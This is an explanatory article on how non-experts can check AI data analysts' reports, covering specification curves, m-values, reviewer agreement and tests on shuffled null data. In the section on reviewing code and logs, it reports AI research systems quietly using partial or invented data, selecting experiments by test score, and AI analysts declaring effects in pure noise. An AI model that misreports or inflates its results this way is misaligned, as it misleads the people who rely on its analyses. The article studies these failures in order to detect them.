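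Only about 7–9% of decisions were silent, meaning that no claim in the report referred to them, yet the model could not recover 36% of decisions from the AI reports. The silent share is lower because the model can see the code when it looks for a claim that refers to each decision, so even a vague claim may be enough. When it recovers decisions from the report, it has to work out what the analyst did from the text alone.

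Suppose the code for the webinar analysis drops customers with no cancellation record and counts accounts with more than 50 users as large. The report includes the sentence "We cleaned the data and adjusted for account size." Someone with the code can link both decisions to that sentence, so neither counts as silent, but someone with only the sentence can't tell that customers were dropped or what the cut-off was. Much of what the reports failed to convey was probably vague in this way rather than missing.

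The silent share is also uncertain. It roughly doubled when the developers used Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus to compare code and text, and they have not established which model was more accurate.

### The choices that moved the verdict

Some omissions matter much more than others. For the 204 AI analyses, ForkSCOPE's developers estimated how much each choice contributed to whether the analyst concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. They fitted a model that predicts this conclusion from the choices, then used Shapley decomposition to divide the variation the model explained among the choices. This method averages each choice's contribution over all the orders in which the choices could enter the model.

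Together the choices explained 49% of the variation in verdicts, or 29% in analyses the model had not been fitted to. The method for calculating standard errors accounted for the most, 11 of the 49 points, followed by the type of regression and the treatment of players without a skin-tone rating, at about 4 points each.

The same choices predicted only 8% of the variation in the size of the estimates. So analysts could reach different verdicts mainly because they disagreed about how precise their estimates were, as two of the human red-card teams did.

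The webinar data could produce the same problem. Suppose the 2,000 customer accounts belong to 400 companies with five accounts each, and that each company either sends everyone to the webinar or sends nobody. If accounts in the same company tend to leave together, the list contains less information than 2,000 unrelated accounts would. With a correlation of 0.5 between accounts in the same company, the standard error grows by a factor of

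√(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = √3 ≈ 1.7

An estimated reduction of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7 is statistically significant. Accounting for the grouping of the data by company raises the standard error to about 2.9, and the estimate is no longer significant. The two analyses may differ by only one setting in the code, and a non-expert has little reason to ask about it.

These shares do not prove that changing the standard errors would have changed the verdicts. The AI analysts chose their own methods, and some had instructions to favour the hypothesis, which could have influenced both their choice of standard errors and their conclusions.

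### What expert reviewers can judge

Miao and colleagues tested expert review as a safeguard, using an AI reviewer, Codex running GPT-5.4. It read the reports from their experiment, in which AI analysts with opposing beliefs had reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The reviewer looked for methodological errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy and passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides. (ForkSCOPE attributes the 86% to Bertran and colleagues, but their auditor passed 67%.) Another AI had already checked each analysis and repaired any faulty calculations of uncertainty, so the pass rate for unrepaired work might well be lower.

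Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. Each analysis had three reviewers, and at least two of the three passed it in 31 of the 40 cases (78%).

However, the reviewers often disagreed. Individual reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, and their agreement score was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what the measure treats as chance. That score implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two people who each passed 69% of analyses at random would agree 0.69² + 0.31² = 57% of the time. This comparison is rough because the published score is an average over pairs of reviewers, but it suggests that one expert's approval is weak evidence that another would approve. The AI reviewer gave the same verdict as the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses.

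Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses. But the reviewers agreed so little that the pass rates are weaker evidence of soundness than they appear. Even reviewers in perfect agreement would have missed the main problem, because they saw only a summary of one specification, covering its outcome, sample, controls, model and standard errors. They did not see the code or the other 99 specifications the analyst had tried before choosing that one. Their instructions were to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen differently.

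Reviewers also had instructions not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same data would share. An unrecorded confounder is one such limitation, so a reviewer can pass an analysis without believing its causal claim.

### Reviewing the code and logs as well

Reading the final code would not have revealed the search either, because Miao and colleagues had each analyst write a clean script that reproduced only the chosen result. The earlier scripts and results files recorded the other specifications, but most readers of a report never receive those files.

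*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much such records help. It studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write a paper about it. The systems built classifiers rather than estimating effects, but some of what they left out would matter in any analysis.

In one test, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so an honest classifier should not score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of 20 runs. In several runs it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory used part of the data in one run and an invented dataset in another, and neither paper mentioned it. The reason recorded in the second run's log was to make training or prototyping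 faster.

Researchers are supposed to choose which experiment to take forward without looking at the test scores, which should provide an independent check at the end. In another test, Luo and colleagues gave each system five experiments to choose from and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. A reader of the finished paper would see a good test score but could not tell that it was the reason for the choice.

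To see whether a reviewer could detect such faults, Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each of four kinds of fault. Half of each set had the fault.

| What the auditor received | Faulty projects it flagged | Sound projects it wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| The paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

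Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% of the projects that selectively reported favourable results, up from 32%.

The false alarms are a bigger problem outside the experiment, where faults may be less common. If 20 of 100 reports had a fault, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 16 of them, but also about 24 of the 80 sound reports, so most of its warnings would be wrong. A manager could still use the warnings as a list of things to ask about. Newer models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the test may have been easier than real auditing because the researchers inserted some of the faults by hand.

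### What business users notice

Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 data analysts check an AI's work using explanations, code, charts and data tables. The analysts moved between following the AI's steps and inspecting the data, whereas a non-expert user often has only the explanation.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how much an explanation helps such users. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly, and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each person read eight analyses by Meta's Llama-3.1-70B of a fictional television company's sales and listed the shortcomings.

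The conditions favoured careful reading. Virk and Liu had edited the explanations to be accurate and accessible, and every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the top three earned a bonus of 75% of their base pay. Even so, participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

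Spotting many of the flaws required no statistical knowledge. When asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. When asked why sales had peaked on certain dates, it ignored holidays, and most of the participants did not object, although they worked in marketing and sales. When it looked for the best levels of advertising and other spending, it did not consider spending more than the company had before, and nobody pointed this out.

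Participants were better at spotting errors in what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. This is a problem for causal claims, because ignoring a confounder is an omission. Some participants also raised mistaken objections. A real estate manager, for example, thought the AI should have used more data for testing than for training. Others disliked having to take abstract measures of accuracy on trust, including a chief marketing officer who wrote, "We're just supposed to trust the results."

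In a second survey, 18 people read explanations that Virk and Liu had broken into numbered steps. For half of the tasks, each step also listed two alternatives that the AI could have chosen. The makers' help pages don't describe such a list as a standard part of an answer.

Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. With groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. But on four other tasks, including both questions that began with "why", people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin. The flaws they found were mostly unrelated to the alternatives, which were often too technical for them to judge. Simply seeing that the AI had made a choice may have led people to think harder about the rest of the analysis. Virk and Liu treat this as early evidence.

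Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and current models make fewer crude errors. Readers would therefore have fewer flaws to find, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

### How people choose between causal stories

Finding a flaw in one report is a different task from choosing between two causal stories about the same data, such as "the webinar prevented cancellations" and "large accounts were never likely to leave". *Choosing between Causal Interpretations* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2024) studied this choice with real money. Participants decided how much to spend on an action that might increase a bonus. Two or three advisers each offered a diagram of what caused what, a recommended amount to spend and, in most rounds, the payoff to expect if the diagram was right. Participants could also open charts of how the variables were related, which contained enough information to rule out the wrong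 diagrams.

The main experiment used 485 university students in Zurich. A simpler version, with three variables instead of four, used 789 adults from across the United States. Ambuehl and Thysen estimated how many people in each group followed each approach.

| Approach | Students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Used the data to identify the correct story every time | 37% | 6% |
| Chose the story that promised the highest payoff | 17% | 41% |
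| Chose the story that recommended spending least | 29% | 38% |

The last two rows can include people who first used the data to rule out some of the stories. About three-quarters of the US adults made no effective use of the data.

Half of the adults were shown which charts were relevant and could open a page explaining what each causal structure implies. This help raised the share who looked at a chart in a typical round from 18% to 34%, but it did not improve their choices. Among the students, 23% preferred more complicated diagrams and 10% preferred simpler ones. A causal narrative with many links may therefore persuade some readers for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

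Ambuehl and Thysen reported more encouraging results from a new experiment in *Choice with Competing Models* (2025). About three-fifths of participants consistently used the data to reject wrong models, without any hints about which of 18 charts to open. Another fifth succeeded only when a simple comparison of two variables was enough. They failed when they had to hold a third variable fixed, which is necessary to see that the webinar gap disappears within each account size. The remaining fifth made no consistent use of the data. Tripling the stakes did not change these results. However, the participants again came from a university pool, so the much weaker performance of the US adults may still be the better guide to the general public.

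Both experiments were also easier than the manager's problem in one important way, because the charts always contained enough information to tell the right explanation from the wrong one, while the customer list alone does not.

The way a report presents payoffs can influence people who cannot use data to choose. In one part of the 2025 experiment, participants had no charts or diagrams. Each adviser used their own model to predict two payoffs, one for following their advice and one for following the other adviser's. About a third of participants chose the most optimistic promise, and the rest chose cautiously. When the screen instead showed what each choice would pay under each of the two models, only about a tenth followed the optimistic promise. Ambuehl and Thysen attribute the difference mainly to a reasoning error. Both of an adviser's figures are calculated as if that adviser's model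 were true, so neither gives the payoff for following the advice when the model is wrong.

An AI analyst's recommendation can have the same gap. Suppose another round of webinars costs $20,000 and would prevent 100 cancellations, saving $500 each, if the causal claim about webinars is true.

| | If webinars prevent cancellations | If account size explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Run more webinars | Gain of $30,000 | Loss of $20,000 |
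| Run no more webinars | $0 | $0 |

A report based on the first story would compare a gain of $30,000 with no gain, which makes the webinars look like an easy decision. Both figures come from the first column, so the report would leave out the possible loss of $20,000 in the second.

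## Placing one result among all the results the data allow

A report from an AI analyst usually gives one main estimate, so the manager can't tell whether other defensible analyses would have produced a similar number. A multiverse analysis checks this directly by running every specification in a declared set of defensible ones and reporting all the results. A specification curve plots those estimates in order of size and shows the choices behind each one beneath it. An m-value measures how extreme a reported result is compared with the results of all the acceptable specifications.

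### Listing and combining the options

Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, using Durante and colleagues' data on the menstrual cycle, religion and politics. In the first of two studies, Durante's team had reported that, when fertile, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

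The first step is to list the choices and the reasonable options for each. Steegen and colleagues found five choices in how Durante's team had prepared the data. They listed five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate when a woman's next period would start, three ways to classify relationships, three rules about irregular cycles and two rules about women who were unsure of their dates. For example, women who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" could be counted as single, counted as in a relationship, or left out. Where possible, the options came from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, so they would have little reason to call them unreasonable.

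Combining the options gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 specifications. Steegen and colleagues removed 60 that were inconsistent because they used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and a different one to date their cycles. They then ran the same test on the remaining 120 versions of the data. Seven (6%) gave a significant result, about what chance would produce on average if there were no effect.

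The manager's webinar data offer a similar menu.

- Controls: none, account size, or account size and time as a customer
- Customers with a blank cancellation record: count them as staying, or drop them
- Outcome: cancelled within 90 days, or at any time since the webinar
- Model: linear, which works directly with percentages, or logistic, which works with odds and converts the answer back

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Without controls, the two models always produce the same difference in percentages, so four of the 24 are duplicates and 20 distinct specifications remain.

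### Reading a specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the plot in *Specification Curve* (2015, final version 2020). They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another.

In a full plot, each specification is a dot in the upper panel, often with its confidence interval, and the dots rise from left to right. Marks in the lower panel show which options produced each dot. The table below presents six of the 20 webinar specifications in the same way. The 0.0 and 10.0 are the adjusted and raw results from the original table, and the other estimates are invented.

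| Reduction in cancellations (points) | −0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controls:** none | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Account size | ● | ● | | | | |
| Account size and time as a customer | | | ● | | | |
| **Blanks:** count as staying | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| Dropped | ● | | ● | | | ● |
| **Outcome:** within 90 days | ● | | | ● | | |
| At any time | | ● | ● | | ● | ● |
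| **Model:** linear | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| Logistic | | | ● | | | |

The top row jumps from 1.1 to 7.6, which suggests that one choice matters a lot. A gradual slope would suggest that many choices each matter a little. The reader can find the important choice by looking for rows whose marks are all on one side of the jump. Here "none" has all its marks on the right, and the two rows that include account size have all theirs on the left. Marks for the treatment of blanks and for the outcome appear on both sides, so those choices move the estimate only a little.

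The share of specifications on each side of the jump depends on which control sets are on the menu, so it is not a probability. Of the full 20 specifications, 16 adjust for account size and give estimates near zero, and four do not and give estimates near 10. The menu happens to contain two control sets with account size and one without. Replacing "account size and time as a customer" with "time as a customer" alone could move eight specifications to the right of the jump and make the split 8 to 12, with no change to the data.

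Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a disputed study, which had reported that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths because people take fewer precautions. They varied which storms to leave out, how to measure femininity, which controls to include, the type of model and the form of the predicted effect, which gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Almost all the estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

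Critics had already published four letters in the same journal, each proposing a different way to analyse the storms. Simonsohn and colleagues say the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 letters with specifications that made the effect go away, and 37 replies defending it. The curve also showed that even with the original study's choices about outliers and controls, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the result non-significant, so readers did not need to settle the critics' disputes about those two points.

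Even when the data allow many possible results, there may be no significant one to find. *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, by Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, examined 294 psychology studies, each typically with thousands of possible results. Only about 30% of the studies had at least one significant result in the predicted direction. The same analytic choice also had different effects in different replications of one protocol. The manager therefore can't rely on a standard list of the choices that matter, because a choice that made no difference in last year's data may change the answer in this year's.

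### Testing the whole curve

Some specifications will give significant results by chance, so a reader needs to know how many to expect when there is no effect. No simple formula gives this number, because the specifications share most of their data. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which broke any link between names and deaths but left everything else as it was. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and repeated the process 500 times.

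In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant. The p-value for the whole curve is 425/500, or 0.85, so the real data look like data with no effect.

They also tested two findings from an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious résumés to real employers. The table summarises each curve in three ways, with the p-value from shuffled data in brackets.

| Claim | Median estimate | Estimates in the predicted direction | Significant in the predicted direction |
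|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.6 more deaths (0.46) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (0.85) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer calls back | 3.1 points fewer (<0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (<0.002) |
| Those applicants gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points less (0.03) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.16) |

The second claim is well supported, the first has no support, and the third is in between. The middle column shows why agreement between analyses can mislead. All 90 estimates of the gap in callbacks had the same direction, but the estimates also all agreed in direction in at least one in eight shuffled datasets. Specifications that use the same records tend to be wrong together, so "98% of analyses agreed" is weak evidence by itself.

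Shuffling works for the hurricanes because any storm could have received any name. Customers, however, chose whether to attend the webinar. Shuffling attendance would also break its link with account size, so a confounder could make the real curve look different from chance. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which draws artificial samples from the data in a way that makes "no effect" true, though it can't remove a confounder omitted from every specification.

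### The m-value

A specification curve describes the whole set of results, while the manager has one report and wants to know where it falls. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for "multiverse value") for this purpose:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

Suppose that 5 of 200 acceptable specifications give an estimate at least as high as the reported one. The smaller share is then 5/200, or 0.025, and m is twice that, 0.05. The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values, which count extreme results in either direction.

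A p-value measures how often chance would produce data this extreme under a fixed analysis, while an m-value measures how often a different analysis of the same data would produce a result this extreme. A small p-value makes chance a less likely explanation for a finding, but a small m-value is a reason for caution because most other acceptable analyses gave a less extreme result. Miao and colleagues describe a result with a small p and a small m as fragile. A large m means only that the result is typical of the acceptable analyses, and it could still be wrong.

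The m-value is an estimate, and it is imprecise when the set of specifications is small. When five of 200 specifications fall in the tail, its standard error is about 0.02, so another 200 specifications could easily give 0.03 or 0.09. With the 20 webinar specifications, even the most extreme estimate has an m of 2 × 1/20, or 0.10, so no result in a set that small can reach the 0.05 level.

### Building the set with AI analysts

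People rarely record the specifications they try and then discard, so the set needed to calculate an m-value was hard to obtain. Agentic Bootstrap, also from Miao and colleagues, uses AI analysts to generate this set. The procedure had four steps for the question of whether immigration affects support for welfare.

1. A language model wrote three personas: one favouring immigration, one opposing it and one neutral.
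2. Twenty AI analysts took each persona and tried 100 specifications each, about 6,000 in total.
3. The software logged every specification, including those the analyst did not choose to report.
4. Other AI agents checked each specification, repaired faulty calculations of uncertainty and rejected those with major errors. That left 4,392.

The personas hold opposing beliefs because a stated belief steers a long search, so each side tries specifications that the other might never explore. The whole set cost about $100.

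Miao and colleagues calculated the m-values from z-statistics. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data supported results ranging from a strongly significant fall in support for welfare to a significant rise. The middle 95% of the estimates themselves was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so someone who read only one report and its interval would have seen about a third of the uncertainty.

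In the set, 71% of the estimates are below zero, and this affects which reports an m-value flags. A report with a z-statistic of −4 falls inside the range and gets no warning, although its p-value is less than one in 10,000, while a report with a z-statistic of +3 falls outside the range with a much weaker p-value of about 0.003.

Miao and colleagues could also predict an estimate's direction from the choices behind it. Given one positive and one negative specification, their model ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. Breznau and colleagues could explain very little of the variation in human teams' estimates, but this difference is partly because direction is easier to predict than size. The 92% may also be too high, because Miao and colleagues divided individual specifications between training and test data, apparently without keeping those from the same run together. The model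 may therefore have trained on near-copies of the specifications it was tested on.

### Do human results in the tails show selective reporting?

Miao and colleagues then placed 897 specifications from 42 human teams within the AI set. If the human results were random draws from that set, about 45 (5%) would have an m-value below 0.05, but about 121 (13.5%) did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the AI analysts. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

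It is also consistent with people simply analysing data differently from the AI analysts, and several signs suggest that they did. About 20% of the human specifications, or around 180, used a type of model that the AI analysts never produced. That is enough that they could account for all 121 specifications in the tails, but Miao and colleagues do not report how many of the 121 used one.

The AI and human results were also screened differently. AI agents had repaired the standard errors in the AI set and removed analyses with major errors, while a human result needed only a usable z-statistic and a team with a known view. A standard error that is too small inflates the z-statistic, as it would have for the red-card team that treated every pairing of a player and a referee as separate evidence. A human team could therefore end up in the tail through an ordinary mistake, without searching for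 a particular result. Comparing only significant results doesn't solve this, because the same mistake makes a result both significant and extreme.

The human teams also had little reason to be selective, because they had submitted their plans first and their co-authorship did not depend on the results. On average, each team reported about 21 specifications rather than a single preferred one.

However, the AI set includes specifications that analysts with strong beliefs tried after seeing earlier results, which probably widened the set and made the human results look less extreme.

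Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different AI system, Codex running GPT-5.4, and the two sets agreed on 93% of decisions about whether a human result was in the tail. This is good evidence that the m-value doesn't depend much on the choice of AI. It doesn't rule out a difference between AI and human practice, because both AI systems could differ from people in the same way. A better test would be to repair the human standard errors by the same rules and count how many results stay in the tails. Until someone does that, we can conclude from the 13.5% that the human results differ from the AI set, but we can't tell what causes the difference.

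The instructions also limit what the set contains. *ForkSCOPE* notes that the AI analysts varied their work along seven prescribed dimensions, such as the outcome, the sample and the controls. How to treat missing answers was not one of them. If the list omits an important choice, the set will be too narrow and some ordinary results will look extreme.

### When the specifications are not equally good

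Counting specifications makes sense only if they are about equally good ways to answer the same question. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simulation of 300 people in whom inflammation increased depression, with a true direct effect of 0.20 on a standardised scale. Combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of controls and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications.

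The median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, some positive and some negative. Anyone reading that curve would probably conclude that the effect was absent or too unstable to trust.

Del Giudice and Gangestad next kept only the specifications they could justify, which used the two best combined measures of inflammation, one set of controls and three outlier rules. All six estimates were significant and fell between 0.14 and 0.16. They were below 0.20 because the blood markers measured inflammation imperfectly. The biggest problem in the full set was controlling for fatigue, which half of the control sets did. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression caused fatigue, and controlling for a shared effect of the cause and the outcome distorts the estimate.

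The correct answer can therefore come from a handful of specifications among more than a thousand. If an analysis involves six choices, each with one right and one wrong option, just one of the 64 combinations is entirely correct. If that combination also gives the highest estimate, its m-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, and the method flags the only correct analysis as extreme. This complicates the common advice, given in Daniel Nettle's textbook chapter *Specification curve analysis*, to be more alert to a fluke when only a few specifications support a conclusion. The advice is sensible when the specifications are equally good.

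A researcher who chooses carefully can still be wrong. Del Giudice and Gangestad also considered a researcher who believes that fatigue is a mediator and therefore controls for it to isolate the direct effect. That researcher would get six estimates between −0.04 and 0.01, which agree with each other just as closely but are all wrong. The two causal accounts fit the data equally well, so no statistical test on those variables could show which is correct.

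Their advice depends on what the analyst knows about each choice. If the options are practically equivalent, such as two common cut-offs for outliers, the analyst should include both. If one is clearly better, the analyst should leave the other out. If nobody knows which is better and the choice matters, the analyst should draw separate curves. The manager's 20 specifications should then become two curves, one with 16 estimates near zero that tre

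 account size as a confounder, and one with four estimates near 10 that treat it as a mediator. The median of all 20 is near zero, which isn't a proper answer to either question.

Someone still has to decide which analysis options are equivalent, and experts disagree. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026) describe two teams that drew specification curves from the same datasets on teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other disputed some of the choices, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes having a group judge which options belong in the set, which at least makes the set less dependent on one person.

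Gelman also co-wrote the 2016 paper, and he and his co-authors now urge people not to take the method too seriously. They think it works best for criticism. A critic who wants to show that a published result could have come out differently may include any analysis the researchers might plausibly have run, even one with a slightly different estimand. But when the goal is to find the right answer, every specification has to target the same estimand, because running a thousand specifications with different estimands can give a false impression of thoroughness.

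The manager can use the method in the first way without much training. The estimate's fall from 10 to zero when account size is added is a good reason not to rely on the report yet. The second way requires knowledge the manager may not have. Simonsohn and colleagues wrote in 2015 that only an expert, not an algorithm, could identify the valid specifications. AI analysts can now write thousands of specifications that reviewers accept as defensible, but this does not show that they are all equally good.

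### A version for non-experts

The simplest version is to rerun the question in separate chats. For each run, the manager writes down the estimate, its interval, the verdict and the main choices, then sorts the runs by estimate. The sorted runs form a small specification curve. Bertran and colleagues drew their curve for the election surveys the same way, with a dot for each AI analyst's run and the analyst's choices marked beneath it.

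If every run reaches the same verdict, the manager can still calculate how much disagreement could remain. Let q be the share of all possible runs that would disagree with that verdict. The chance that n runs all agree is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the largest share still reasonably compatible with what the manager saw. For ten runs, q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

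| Runs that gave the main verdict | Share of further runs that could disagree (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 9 of 10 | 39% |
| 8 of 10 | 51% |

These are upper bounds, and the true share may be much lower. But even if ten runs agree, as many as one in four further runs could disagree, and if two of the ten disagree, the main verdict might not hold in a majority of further runs. The bounds apply only to the same model and wording, and they don't account for an error that every run shares.

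Ten runs are also too few for a useful m-value. Even if the original report's estimate is higher than those of all ten reruns, the share of runs at least that high could be as much as 26%, which would not make the estimate unusual. To be reasonably sure that the share is below 2.5%, and m therefore below 0.05, the manager would need about 119 reruns, all with lower estimates.

The runs are more useful as a source of options. An AI analyst asked to list alternatives to its analysis may leave out those it never considered, but ten separate runs will often differ on a few choices that the manager would not have thought of. The manager can collect those choices and ask a new chat to run every sensible combination and list each estimate in a table with the options used. The table will include combinations that no single run used and show which choices change the estimate.

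When one run's result differs from the rest, the manager should look at it closely before accepting the majority result. If nine runs show no effect and the tenth shows a reduction of 10 points, the table of choices may show that only the tenth left out account size. The manager then needs to find out whether the large accounts were already large before the webinar, which the company's old billing records are more likely to show than an eleventh run.

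## Testing the AI analyst where the answer is known

Rerunning a question shows how much an AI analyst's answers vary, but not how often it would report an effect that isn't there. To find that out, the manager needs data for which they already know the answer. They can randomly shuffle the cancellation column, so that only chance can link attendance and cancellation. This produces null data, meaning data altered so that the relation asked about is known to be absent. If an AI analyst reports that the webinar cut cancellations in the shuffled list too, its "yes" about the real list is weak evidence.

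Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the strength of a convincing result as a ratio:

Λ = P(convincing result | claim true) ÷ P(convincing result | claim false)

Suppose an AI analyst says "yes" 90% of the time when a webinar works and 45% of the time when it doesn't. The ratio of these rates, Λ, is 2, so a "yes" turns even odds that the webinar works into odds of two to one. If the false-positive rate were 5% instead of 45%, Λ would be 18. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI raises the false-positive rate by making convincing results easier to produce, and that better presentation adds no evidence. This rate can be measured by testing the analyst on null data, where there is no effect to find.

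### The Yes check and the Overlap check

Rewolinski and colleagues built a test of this kind from 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex analysed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers made null data by shuffling every column separately, which breaks every relation between the columns.

They also made five changes that should not affect a competent analyst's conclusion:

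- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with labels such as "feature1"
- swapping the column names around, without changing the data or the descriptions of the columns
- starting the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes
- starting it with a strong belief that the answer is no

They ran each change 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the null data, giving 100 scores of each kind per dataset. Swapping the names is the harshest change, because a careful person might also mistake one column for another. In a separate analysis of each step, swapping the names tended to disturb the conclusions most.

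The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. Rewolinski and colleagues drew 100 scores at random from the 100 they had, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did this 10,000 times. A dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or below.

The Overlap check compares the scores from real and null data. It smooths each set into a curve with an area of 1 and measures the area that the two curves share:

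OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx, for x from 0 to 100

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of scores are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues counted anything below 0.2 as a pass. With yes-or-no answers, the overlap is the smaller of the two "yes" shares plus the smaller of the two "no" shares. If nine of ten real runs and one of ten null runs return "yes", the overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If five of ten null runs return "yes" instead, the overlap rises to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

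| | Passes the Overlap check | Fails the Overlap check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the Yes check** | The "yes" is stable, and noise rarely produces similar scores | The answers lean towards "yes", but noise often produces similar scores |
| **Fails the Yes check** | The real data produce different scores from noise, but not high enough for a "yes" | Nothing supports a "yes" |

Rewolinski and colleagues interpret the bottom-left result as a weak positive signal. But the overlap doesn't show which scores are higher, so a dataset whose real scores were clearly lower than its null scores would also land there. This could happen, for example, if webinar attenders cancelled more often.

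### Results on 11 datasets

Of the 11 datasets, five passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. Yet every dataset produced a "yes" in at least one run on the real data, so someone who asked only once could have got a "yes" on any of the six that failed a check. The table shows six of the 11 datasets.

| Question | Average score, null data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
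|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Do feminine hurricane names lead to fewer precautions? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
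| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |

The mortgage and school questions have similar average scores on the real data, and only the Overlap check separates them. Both results are close. The school data would have passed with a threshold of 0.3, and the mortgage data passed the Yes check with an average of just 53. The Yes check only tests whether the average is above 50, so with enough runs even a slight lean towards "yes" will pass. Extra runs show more clearly how the AI analyst tends to answer from the same data, but they add no new evidence about mortgages.

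For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to give the same result as all 100. The close calls needed far more runs. With fewer than about 50, the school data got its final classification less than half the time, and the mortgage result did not settle until about 100 runs. With two or three runs, a dataset can pass the Yes check because every score happens to be above 50.

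Passing both checks also doesn't mean that an effect is large enough to matter. In another test, Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the pure noise with data in which the signal explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The red-card and mortgage questions then failed, because GPT-5.2-Codex tended to answer "yes" for the tiny signal as well.

### How the agent found effects in noise

Most of the "yes" answers on null data came from misreading p-values or from relying on the most favourable of several tests. In one run on the shuffled affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The two p-values, 0.78 and 0.87, gave no evidence of a difference. GPT-5.2-Codex nevertheless gave the claim a score of 80 and wrote that the data supported it.

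Another question was whether age, sex and help from another chimpanzee influence how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts. On shuffled data, one run found no effect of age or help but got p = 0.012 for sex, and answered with a weak "yes" of 60. False positives like this are more likely when a question names several causes, because three independent tests on noise produce at least one significant result at the 5% level about 14% of the time.

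A non-expert can catch the first mistake by checking whether a claimed effect has a large p-value. The second is harder to spot because each test may be correct and the report may not mention all of them.

### Newer models on null data

Newer models also find effects in noise. Liu's November 2026 forecasting test used 110 simulated series of investment returns with nothing to predict and 80 with a weak but real predictor. The analysts answered "yes" if they expected to beat a simple average. In a second version, they were to answer "yes" only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried.

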